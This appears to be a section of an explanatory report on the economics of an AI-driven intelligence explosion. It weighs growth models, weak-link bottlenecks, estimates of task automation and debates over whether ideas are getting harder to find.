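The decline seems to have levelled off since about 2010. But *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023, estimates that a novel drug costs over $3.5 billion and describes the improvements as transient. American regulators approved many new drugs in 2020 and 2021, then only 37 in 2022, the fewest since 2016. AI has not yet clearly changed the trend. In *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (2026), Mark Gerstein, a professor of biomedical informatics at Yale, says researchers have had less success discovering drugs with AI than they had hoped.

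### Why improvements become rarer

A simple model of search shows how discoveries could grow harder to make even if researchers never become less skilled. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treats research as a series of random draws. Each draw is a new technique for making some product, and the researcher learns its quality only after drawing it. Firms use the best technique found so far, so a draw matters only if it is better than all the earlier ones.

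Suppose researchers have drawn n techniques for a product, each equally likely to be the best. The chance that the latest one is the best is 1/n, so the tenth draw has a 10% chance of setting a record and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) compares this with the weather. If temperatures follow no trend and days are independent, the chance that today is the hottest of the last K days is 1/K. The result holds for any distribution of quality, as long as two draws never tie.

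Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records after n draws:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Ten draws produce about three records, a thousand produce 7.5, and a million produce 14.4. Each further tenfold increase in draws adds only 2.3 more records.

If a constant number of researchers, L, each make one draw per year, they have made L × t draws after t years, and they set records at a rate of L/(L × t) = 1/t per year. The number of researchers cancels out. After 50 years of work, a team of a thousand and a team of ten both set records at a rate of about one every 50 years. The larger team has much better techniques by then, but it doesn't improve them more often.

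If the number of researchers instead grows by 4% a year, the total number of past draws eventually grows at the same rate, and each product keeps getting a new record about once every 25 years. Steady improvement therefore requires the number of draws to grow exponentially. Kortum built the model partly to explain why the number of patents granted to Americans had shown little trend since the 1920s while the number of researchers had grown greatly.

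How much each record adds does depend on the distribution of qualities. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the work, proves that only a Pareto distribution makes the average record the same percentage improvement however good the previous best was. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw is better than x is x^(−β). With β = 3, a technique twice as good is eight times as rare. After K draws the best technique then has a quality A that is roughly K^(1/β), and its growth rate is

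g = (1/β) × L/K = (1/β) × L/A^β

This is Jones's equation with λ = 1. Jones had included the fishing-out effect to fit the data, but here it measures how rare very good techniques are. With β = 3 and research effort growing at 4% a year, each product improves by about 40% every 25 years, or 1.3% a year, which matches the American record.

The match is less impressive than it looks because β could be set to whatever value fit. Kortum notes that statistical studies usually find that productivity rises by less than 0.1% for each 1% increase in the total stock of past research, which implies a β above 10. With a β that high, the model explains the share of people who work in research but only 10–20% of the growth in productivity.

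The model also makes strong assumptions about the space of ideas. The pool of undiscovered techniques never changes, so one discovery cannot make others easier. Draws are independent, so researchers learn nothing from failures about where to look next. They also cannot concentrate on products that others have neglected. Kortum left out the effect of one discovery on another for simplicity, and suggests adding it by letting each success improve the pool. The invention of the microscope, for example, made many later discoveries possible. If discoveries improved the pool fast enough, records would not have to become rarer.

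The model also predicts that the flow of important new ideas will stay constant if research effort grows steadily, but Jones shows that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and scientific publications have all risen substantially. In Jones's own model, ideas are combinations, and very good ones are rarer than in a Pareto distribution. Each new idea is therefore a smaller improvement, and the economy needs more of them every year.

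### What the position claims

On this view, growth can continue as long as research effort keeps growing. Bloom and colleagues compare the situation to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. If research effort grew more slowly, growth would slow too, and they think slower growth in effort may already have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown since the early 2000s.

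Likewise, a one-time addition of automated researchers would speed up growth only for a while, but rapid growth could continue if their number kept rising quickly. Jones, whose equation underlies most of this argument, lists AI among the forces that could speed up growth, if machines can replace people in producing ideas.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to Ray Kurzweil's forecast that accelerating technology would produce superhuman machines by about 2045. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. In their view, faster computers would not overcome it, because building software as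 capable as a person would first require a deep scientific understanding of how human thinking works.

That last step has not held up well. Engineers built today's language models by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain. But the brake could apply to AI research as much as to neuroscience. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, has used it to argue against a runaway loop of self-improvement. He expects AI to become central to building better AI, but he also expects the systems to become more complicated and each further gain to take more work, so that progress continues without an explosion.

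François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, goes further and argues that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he observes that people with extraordinarily high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things. He argues that beyond a certain point, achievement depends more on people's circumstances, their tools and the knowledge their civilisation has built up. Chollet also points out that science already improves itself by producing better instruments, computers and methods. Yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people were working on it. If science improves itself and still progresses only steadily, he sees little reason to expect anything different from AI.

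The trouble with this argument is that we can infer very little from a steady rate of progress until we know how fast research effort was growing. Transistor counts and corn yields both grew at fairly steady rates while research productivity fell. But the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort on chips doubled about four times, so the returns to research, r, were about 5. For the economy as a whole, r was about one third, a difference that no one could have seen from the smoothness of the two curves alone.

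Yet if a technology could do its own research, progress would accelerate with r = 5 and slow down with r = 1/3. In the history of science that Chollet describes, the feedback was much weaker. Better physics did not produce proportionally more physicists, and the number of researchers grew mostly because populations grew and governments and companies hired a larger share of people to do research.

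Chollet's diminishing returns to intelligence can go into the growth equation too. Suppose that doubling the capability of AI multiplies its research effort by only 2^s, where s is less than 1. Research effort is then C × A^s, and progress accelerates if

s × r > 1

If r were 5, as it was for chips, progress would accelerate for any s above 0.2. If r were one third, progress would accelerate only if doubling capability multiplied research effort more than eightfold. So diminishing returns to intelligence make an explosion less likely, but they don't rule it out.

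The complexity brake is a stronger objection if its effect grows over time. The calculation above treats β as constant, but the cancer research that Bloom and colleagues studied became easier before it became harder. If β rises as AI systems become more complicated, a loop that starts by accelerating could stall later. Neither Allen and Greaves nor Chollet measured how quickly that might happen. The r of 5 for chips also comes from decades in which effort grew by about 7% a year, and it may not hold if effort grows a thousandfold in a few years. The relevant r for AI is therefore that of AI research itself, and estimates of it differ.

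## The case that the slowest step sets the pace

Research projects have steps, and a surplus at one step may be useless at the next. Most of the calculations so far leave this out. They treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough automated researchers can make up for a shortage of anything else. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides a scientific project into choosing a question, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. If AI proposes a thousand designs a day to a laboratory that can test ten, the laboratory still gets ten results a day, much as the economy in Weitzman's model could test only the combinations it could pay for.

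### Tasks that cannot replace one another

Suppose that a project needs two equally important groups of tasks, and that people or machines carry them out in amounts X₁ and X₂. Economists usually write the output as

Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant-elasticity formula raises each amount to the power ρ, averages the results, and then undoes the power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, as in Forethought's calculation, and at σ = 0 output equals the smaller amount. Whenever σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so an enormous amount raised to the power ρ adds almost nothing to the average, and output depends almost entirely on the other input.

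Take σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1:

Y = 1 / (½/X₁ + ½/X₂)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the first input raises output to 1.33, a tenfold increase raises it to 1.82, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98. With an unlimited amount of the first input, output is 2. Average speed works the same way on a journey with two legs of equal length, initially travelled at the same speed. Even covering one leg instantly would only halve the total time and double the average speed.

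A slow step does not always create such a ceiling. *AI in Science* models research productivity as the product of the productivities of four stages. A slow testing stage lowers the total, but a tenfold improvement in design still raises it tenfold. The third position in this debate depends on the stronger assumption that σ is below 1.

If a share s of all tasks, measured by cost, becomes unlimitedly productive and nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by a factor of

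(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In practice something else would change, because the people who used to do those tasks could do others. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this. If workers are equally good at every task and all of them move to the tasks that machines cannot do, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). The ceilings, as multiples of the original output, are then:

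| Share of tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3, other tasks unchanged | σ = 0.5, other tasks unchanged | σ = 0.5, workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last few tasks matter most. In the middle column, going from 98% to 99% doubles the ceiling, just as going from 0% to 50% does.

### When automation speeds up growth

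*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) puts these tasks into a growth model. It starts from a pattern the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, so industries that improve slowly make up a growing share. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

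In one simulation, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate rather than speeding up indefinitely. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, but they still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. This is one possible explanation for why the growth rate has stayed roughly the same through two centuries of automation.

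When the tasks are those of research, the outcome depends on how automation proceeds. With σ below 1, a single round of automation that then stops has only a level effect, as long as β is above zero. Continuing automation does more. If the human share of research tasks shrinks by a fraction θ (theta) each year, a fixed staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and its effective size grows at the rate θ/(1−σ). With λ = 1, and with the number of researchers growing at the rate n, the steady growth rate becomes

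g = (θ/(1−σ) + n) / β

For example, if machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, with σ = 0.5 and β = 3, automation has the same effect as 4% yearly growth in the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers could then sustain growth of 1.3% a year, and a number that also grew by 4% a year could sustain 2.7%, which is faster but not explosive.

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires machines to take over every task. If they do so only in producing goods, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any date. If they do so in research, technology can become infinite in finite time, provided β is below 1. Aghion and colleagues also show that partial automation can be enough for an explosion if σ equals 1. If σ is above 1, accumulating machines is enough, without further automation. The researchers take that last result as a reason to think σ is below 1, since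 economies have accumulated machines for centuries without exploding.

### The record of past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links have mattered, setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Studies of how firms trade off machines against workers nearly always find an elasticity below 1. One review puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers report values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

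Spending on computers is further evidence. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen to 3.0%, after rising from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown as computing became cheaper.

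Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work. They calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

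That figure is sensitive to its assumptions, and falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If automation was only half as fast as the AI tool estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines shrinks to a minimum of 0.1 points, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. The estimates of σ are also for ordinary production. The model assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, which is unlikely to be true of AI research, where much of the work is writing and running code.

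### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward with β = 3, allowing research to be automated too. Automation then produces more ideas, which lead to further automation. They considered three outcomes: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. The three scenarios end in explosive growth, near-stagnation and something in between, but their paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. At this pace, whether some jobs will always need people therefore makes no difference to growth this century.

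In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a later run that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13%. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor in reply to the paper, gives 2040 as the year for that figure. Jones sums up by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly".

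The two scenarios differ mainly in the initial speed of automation, x. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop by a number Φ (phi), and progress explodes if it exceeds 1. With people improving at 0.5% a year and initial growth of 3%, it is approximately

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Φ is just under 1 at the historical x of 1.7%, and about 2 at the computer industry's 4%. By this approximation, an x of 1.75% would be enough for an eventual explosion. Even in the historical scenario, growth eventually approaches about 19% a year if people's share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero without ever reaching it, but this takes so long that it hardly matters for anyone alive today. The model therefore shows that weak links delay an explosion, not that they prevent one, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

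### What limited automation is worth

Charles Jones makes the same case without simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the published version. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer if σ is 0.5.

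For a larger change, Jones supposes that AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of all inputs, and finds that output rises by 19%. In an earlier version, which *AI in Science* cites, AI takes over only a third of the economy but output rises by 50%. The difference comes from σ, since the results correspond to σ = 0.5 in the earlier version and σ = 0.2 in the later one. With σ = 0.5, output in the later version would double. The formula assumes that displaced office workers stay idle, so the gain would be larger if they found other work.

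In his slides from May 2026, Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. He also notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised medical schools to stop training them, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and automating it made the others more valuable. According to Jones, growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

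Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2017 model, applied the argument to research in 2025. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), he found that steps in the research process that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. The limit depends on how much of the cost of research goes to each step.

Forethought's calculation for a century of progress in a decade required research effort to grow about 620-fold, and it put wages at about 70% of research spending. If AI made researchers' labor infinitely productive but laboratories and equipment did not increase, research effort would rise only 3.3-fold at σ = 0.5. Reaching 620-fold would require a σ of about 0.84, and the ceiling disappears only when σ is 1 or more.

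### How quickly the remaining share shrinks

A ceiling on research limits progress only if it stays fixed. Let u be the share of research tasks that only people can do. With σ = 0.5, and with researchers free to move between tasks, the ceiling is proportional to 1/u², so it rises fourfold each time u halves. If u shrinks quickly enough, human tasks might never hold research back for long, even if some always remain.

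Tadepalli works out how quickly is quickly enough. Suppose that u = A^(−μ), which means that a 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human share by about μ% (mu). The most research that L people can support is then L × A^(μ/(1−σ)), however many automated researchers work alongside them. Substituting this into Jones's growth equation gives an upper limit on the growth rate:

g ≤ δ L^λ A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

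If the exponent on A is negative, the limit falls as technology advances, and progress must eventually slow down. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires

λμ > (1 − σ)β

With λ = 1, σ = 0.5 and β = 3, μ has to exceed 1.5, so each doubling of technology must eliminate almost two thirds of the remaining human tasks. With β = 0.5, eliminating 16% of them is enough. The two objections to a fast takeoff therefore reinforce each other, because automation has to proceed faster as discoveries become harder.

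This seems to contradict the finding of Aghion and colleagues that an explosion needs complete automation when σ is below 1. But they considered cases where the automated share stays fixed or the human share shrinks at a constant yearly rate. In Tadepalli's model, the human share shrinks faster as AI progress speeds up, and it can keep shrinking forever without reaching zero. Progress must also meet a second condition, on how efficiently AI uses a fixed stock of chips.

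To estimate μ, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. In these data, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The lengths of METR's 96 test tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not yet do. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power.

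On these figures, software improvements alone would shrink the human share of AI research by about 69% a year, while acceleration requires only about 28%. Expressed as continuous rates, the share shrinks 3.45 times as fast as acceleration requires. The 95% interval for this ratio is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22, but the share shrinks fast enough in 85% of Tadepalli's simulations.

The estimate assumes that only length makes a task difficult. On that assumption, a model with a ten-hour horizon can do every task shorter than ten hours and none longer. But a weak link could be a short task that AI cannot do at all, such as deciding which result to trust, and longer horizons on programming tests would not reveal it. The order of the tasks can also matter. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that the gains from automation depend on whether the steps that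 AI can do are next to each other in a workflow, not only on how many there are.

In other models, growth can also explode without full automation. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson and others in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the human share of tasks shrinks ever more slowly in the long run, yet growth can still explode as machines accumulate.

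For the economy as a whole, people who expect slow growth must assume that machines will take over the remaining tasks only gradually, as in the past. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. If the human share fell at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, it would take more than 170 years to go from 19% to 1%. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, it would take over 70 years. The share falls faster in Jones and Tonetti's simulations because automation speeds up over time.

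At the rate Tadepalli estimates for AI research, the same fall would take two and a half years. Anyone who expects explosive economy-wide growth must assume that physical work will follow a similar path. Bayesian Investor assumes this and predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, although other limits, such as energy, would remain. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that METR's trend comes mainly from software engineering. Nobody knows whether it extends to physical work, and even if robots improved as quickly as language models, factories would still have to build enough of them.

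A self-sustaining acceleration in AI itself would require AI to quickly take over the tasks of AI research, but not those of electricians or kindergarten teachers. However, Tadepalli's calculation covers only the work of researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments.

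## What the fall in research productivity measures

Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in a decade and Jones and Tonetti's simulations both take β from the American record, in which research productivity falls 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. That number measures the gap between two series, but not its cause. Discoveries may be running short. But researchers may also have become less able or need longer to train, the institutions that pay for research may have got worse, or the ratio may be a poor measure of discovery. The cause matters a good deal for AI, because automated researchers would face some of these problems but not others.

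### Percentages and amounts

Bloom and colleagues count anything that raises productivity by a fixed percentage as one idea. In *Should-Read*, a short comment on their working paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) agreed that progress was getting harder by that standard and asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?"

The result for corn depends on that choice. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, an essay for the OECD, takes American agricultural research as roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. Yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 to 150. That was a gain of 1.5% a year at the start and 1% at the end. Research productivity therefore fell by a third in percentages and stayed the same in bushels. (Bloom and colleagues count only research on seed, which grew enormously, so in their data corn looks worse on either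 measure.)

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, imagine a wheat crop that yields 100 bushels per acre in 1970. The yield grows by 3% a year at first, slowing steadily to 2% by 2010, while the number of researchers stays the same. Research productivity therefore falls by a third when measured in percentage growth. But the yield has reached about 270 bushels by 2010, so 2% growth adds 5.4 bushels a year, compared with 3 in 1970, and research productivity measured in bushels rises by 80%.

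Chip makers added more than a million times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971, while research effort rose 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of measuring progress inconsistently, using percentages for crop yields but not for life expectancy, although both rise by steady amounts. The choice of measure affects the result for medicine too. Death rates climb steeply with age, so each extra year of life may take more ideas than the last. If life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research became 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006.

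Productivity in the economy as a whole may grow by constant amounts, as corn yields do. In *Additive Growth* (2023), Philippon tested whether the yearly gains in total factor productivity grow as its level rises, as they must if growth is exponential, and found no evidence that they do. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon report that a statistical comparison favours constant gains for the United States even when it starts out weighted against them. On this view, the growth rate drifts towards zero, although living standards keep rising by increasing amounts.

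The yearly gain has not always been constant, though. Philippon's model requires it to step up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Three steps in three centuries look a lot like slow acceleration, and the model does not predict when the next one will come.

American research productivity also fell when measured by absolute gains instead of percentage growth. Over 70 years, productivity grew roughly 1.5% a year, or about 2.8-fold in total. Its percentage growth rate fell by a factor of 1.8, so the absolute yearly gain rose about 1.6-fold. Research effort rose 23-fold, so research productivity by this measure fell about 14-fold. If the yearly gain has been flat since 1930, as Philippon believes, research productivity fell 23-fold.

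| Series | Research productivity in percentages | Research productivity in amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold fall | 64,000-fold rise |
| Invented wheat crop, 1970–2010 | 33% fall | 80% rise |
| Corn with constant research, 1980–2008 | 33% fall | no change |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 41-fold fall | about 14-fold fall |

Bloom and colleagues made a similar point in a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay. They argued that if even gains of a constant absolute size take exponentially more research, then exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve.

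When AI does the research, the choice of yardstick stops being a matter of taste. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, a fixed staff adds constant amounts to technology if β = 1. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that L = C × A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C A

which is exponential growth. A technology whose growth rate would sink towards zero under a fixed human staff would keep growing by a constant percentage if it supplied its own researchers. So Philippon's finding is less discouraging for AI than it sounds, provided that a fixed staff really can deliver the constant amounts. In the American economy it took a growing one.

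### What productivity statistics leave out

Total factor productivity reflects more than technology, so it can fall even when no technology has been lost. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, as Guzey and colleagues point out, the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled.

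Recessions, badly allocated capital and changes in what people buy can all lower the number. Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath, who traces much of the American slowdown since 2000 to causes such as rising spending on services and workers moving house less often. GDP also largely misses the value of free products. Wikipedia has over 60 times as many articles as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had, but sales of the *Britannica* counted towards GDP and Wikipedia has almost no sales.

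These are good reasons not to infer technological progress from the productivity statistics year by year, but it is much harder to explain the whole decline with them. If research productivity had stayed constant since the 1930s, growth would have reached nearly 35% a year, so mismeasurement could account for the decline only if the statistics understated growth by more than 30 percentage points a year. Guzey and colleagues use a thought experiment to gauge the understatement. Someone who would rather earn $100,000 with the internet than $200,000 without it gets at least $100,000 a year of value from it, nearly all of it outside GDP. That is equivalent to doubling their income, or about 2.3% growth a year over the 30 years in which the internet arrived.

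An error of that size would still change β considerably. On a steady path with λ = 1, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by that of technology, or about 4.3% / 1.5% = 2.9. If technology has actually grown by 3% a year, β is about 1.4 and the returns to research are about 0.7. The returns would exceed 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, only if technology had grown by more than 4.3% a year, almost three times the measured rate. People who study AI research can avoid this problem by measuring the technology directly, for example by the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. But estimates of β from economy-wide data are affected by the errors in productivity statistics.

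### Less able researchers

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise in research on computer chips into a fall. They first leave out research on other products, which Bloom and colleagues also tried, and which reduces the rise to 8-fold. They then suppose that half of the remaining research had nothing to do with packing more transistors onto chips, which reduces the rise to 4-fold. Next, they suppose that the average chip researcher became a quarter as productive because the most gifted people went into software, which removes the rise altogether. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic firms made the work twice as hard, which leaves the effort behind Moore's law at half its starting level.

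They don't believe this result themselves. Bloom and colleagues asked in reply whether anyone thinks the number of equally good researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. But other economists have since studied the adjustment for talent in detail.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers must on average be less able. In their model, people differ in general ability and in their talents for research and for other graduate jobs. They choose whether to go to college, and then whether to become researchers. Ekerdt and Wu use census data and a national survey of graduates to estimate how widely these abilities vary.

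The estimate depends on two patterns in earnings. Pay among researchers has become more unequal since 1960, as the model predicts if weaker candidates join a strong group. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of research are weaker than the average researcher.

Ekerdt and Wu infer from these patterns that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. A July 2026 update puts the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, or 37.6% between 1970 and 2021. Almost all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who go into research has declined, which slightly raised the average.

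Other evidence points in the same direction. Government surveys began following one group of Americans in 1979 and another in 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread aptitude scores than those in the earlier group, but the same was not true of other workers. Ekerdt and Wu also compared inventors by the decade of their first patent. For patents granted in the same year and field, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, though some of that gap may reflect inexperience. In Denmark, the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially when the government expanded enrolment after 2002.

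The size of the fall in researchers' ability is less certain. It depends mostly on how much the spread of earnings widened, and in the model all of the widening comes from changes in who went to college and who went into research. American earnings became more unequal for other reasons too, such as rising pay at the top of many professions. If some of the widening among researchers had the same causes, their ability fell by less than the model implies.

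Ekerdt and Wu find that the average graduate also became less able, so dividing by graduate wages does not fully correct for weaker researchers. Their 49% is about 1.2% a year, close to the one-point correction in Bloom and colleagues' appendix, after which most of the decline in research productivity remained.

Ekerdt and Wu calculate a larger effect on long-run growth. They treat the fall in ability as temporary because college attendance cannot rise forever. When they separate it from the permanent fishing-out effect, models like Jones's predict long-run growth 1.85 times as high, or about half a percentage point more. In the formula g = λn/β, this amounts to lowering β from 3 to about 1.6. With λ = 1, the returns to research would then be about 0.6, still too low for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

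The millionth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, so adding automated researchers does not require recruiting weaker ones. But copies tend to be wrong about the same things. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Song and others on leading models from four companies, whose errors in chemistry and physics had pairwise correlations above 0.8. Researchers with the same blind spots duplicate each other's failures, so a lower λ could offset part of AI's gain in average ability.

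### The burden of knowledge

Researchers may also be as gifted as ever but have more to learn. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. As knowledge accumulates, people have to study for longer or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones found that inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Mastroianni (2022), in *Ideas aren't getting harder to find and anyone who tells you otherwise*, quotes the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who thinks the days are probably gone when a doctoral student with a full-time job could write four revolutionary papers alone, as Einstein did in 1905.

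Longer training alone cannot explain much of the decline. Someone who starts research at 35 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses a quarter of a 40-year career, which lowers research productivity by a factor of 1.3. Ritter (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that the number of people doing research has grown a great deal even after discounting for the extra years of training.

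Larger teams could matter more. If a discovery that one person used to make now takes five specialists, research productivity falls to a fifth of its earlier level, even though the discovery is no smaller and nobody has become less able. Part of what looks like a shortage of discoveries would then reflect the extra labor needed when knowledge is divided among many people.

This is the possible cause that AI seems most likely to remove, since every copy of a trained model starts work at the frontier. Castellacci and colleagues expect that AI could in principle make existing knowledge easier to navigate and let small teams do work that used to need large ones. Training gets more expensive as models grow, but the developer can spread that cost over millions of copies.

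However, the gain would be only a level effect if each discovery still makes the next one harder for reasons unrelated to training.

### Ideas without growth

If discoveries were getting scarcer, firms should be getting fewer of them for their money. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms. They split the path from research to growth into two steps and found no general decline in the first, from research to patents. The average number of patents per unit of research input has been rising, and a given percentage increase in research brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to.

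The link between patents and growth has also been fairly steady. Firms whose patenting grows faster see faster growth in output per worker. But the growth that remains after Fort and colleagues account for patents has declined. They conclude that innovation contributes as much to growth as it did four decades ago, and that something else is slowing firms' growth.

However, patents don't all represent the same amount of discovery. The steady link is between growth rates, and as a firm accumulates patents, a 10% increase represents more inventions than it once did. Each invention could therefore add a smaller percentage to productivity, as in Jones's model of recipes, while the link between the growth rates stayed the same. Fort and colleagues' results still cast doubt on the firm-level evidence from Bloom and colleagues, who use a firm's growth as a sign of new ideas. If growth has weakened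 for reasons unrelated to invention, that evidence overstates the fall in research productivity.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. If so, automated researchers could produce many inventions that add little to GDP. This would affect AI research less, because a laboratory that finds a better training method can use it the same week without finding a customer.

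### Disruptive papers

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a decline in science itself in a 2023 *Nature* study of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each work by what later authors cite along with it. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the work but none of the work's own references, which suggests that the work has displaced what came before. It counts as −1 if it cites both, and as 0 if it cites only the references. The average score fell steeply between 1945 and 2010.

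Funk told Marketplace that the team was surprised to find the decline more or less everywhere (*Disruptive advancements in science are slowing, new report shows*, 2023). Fields of very different ages are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time, whereas a flaw in the data would affect all of them.

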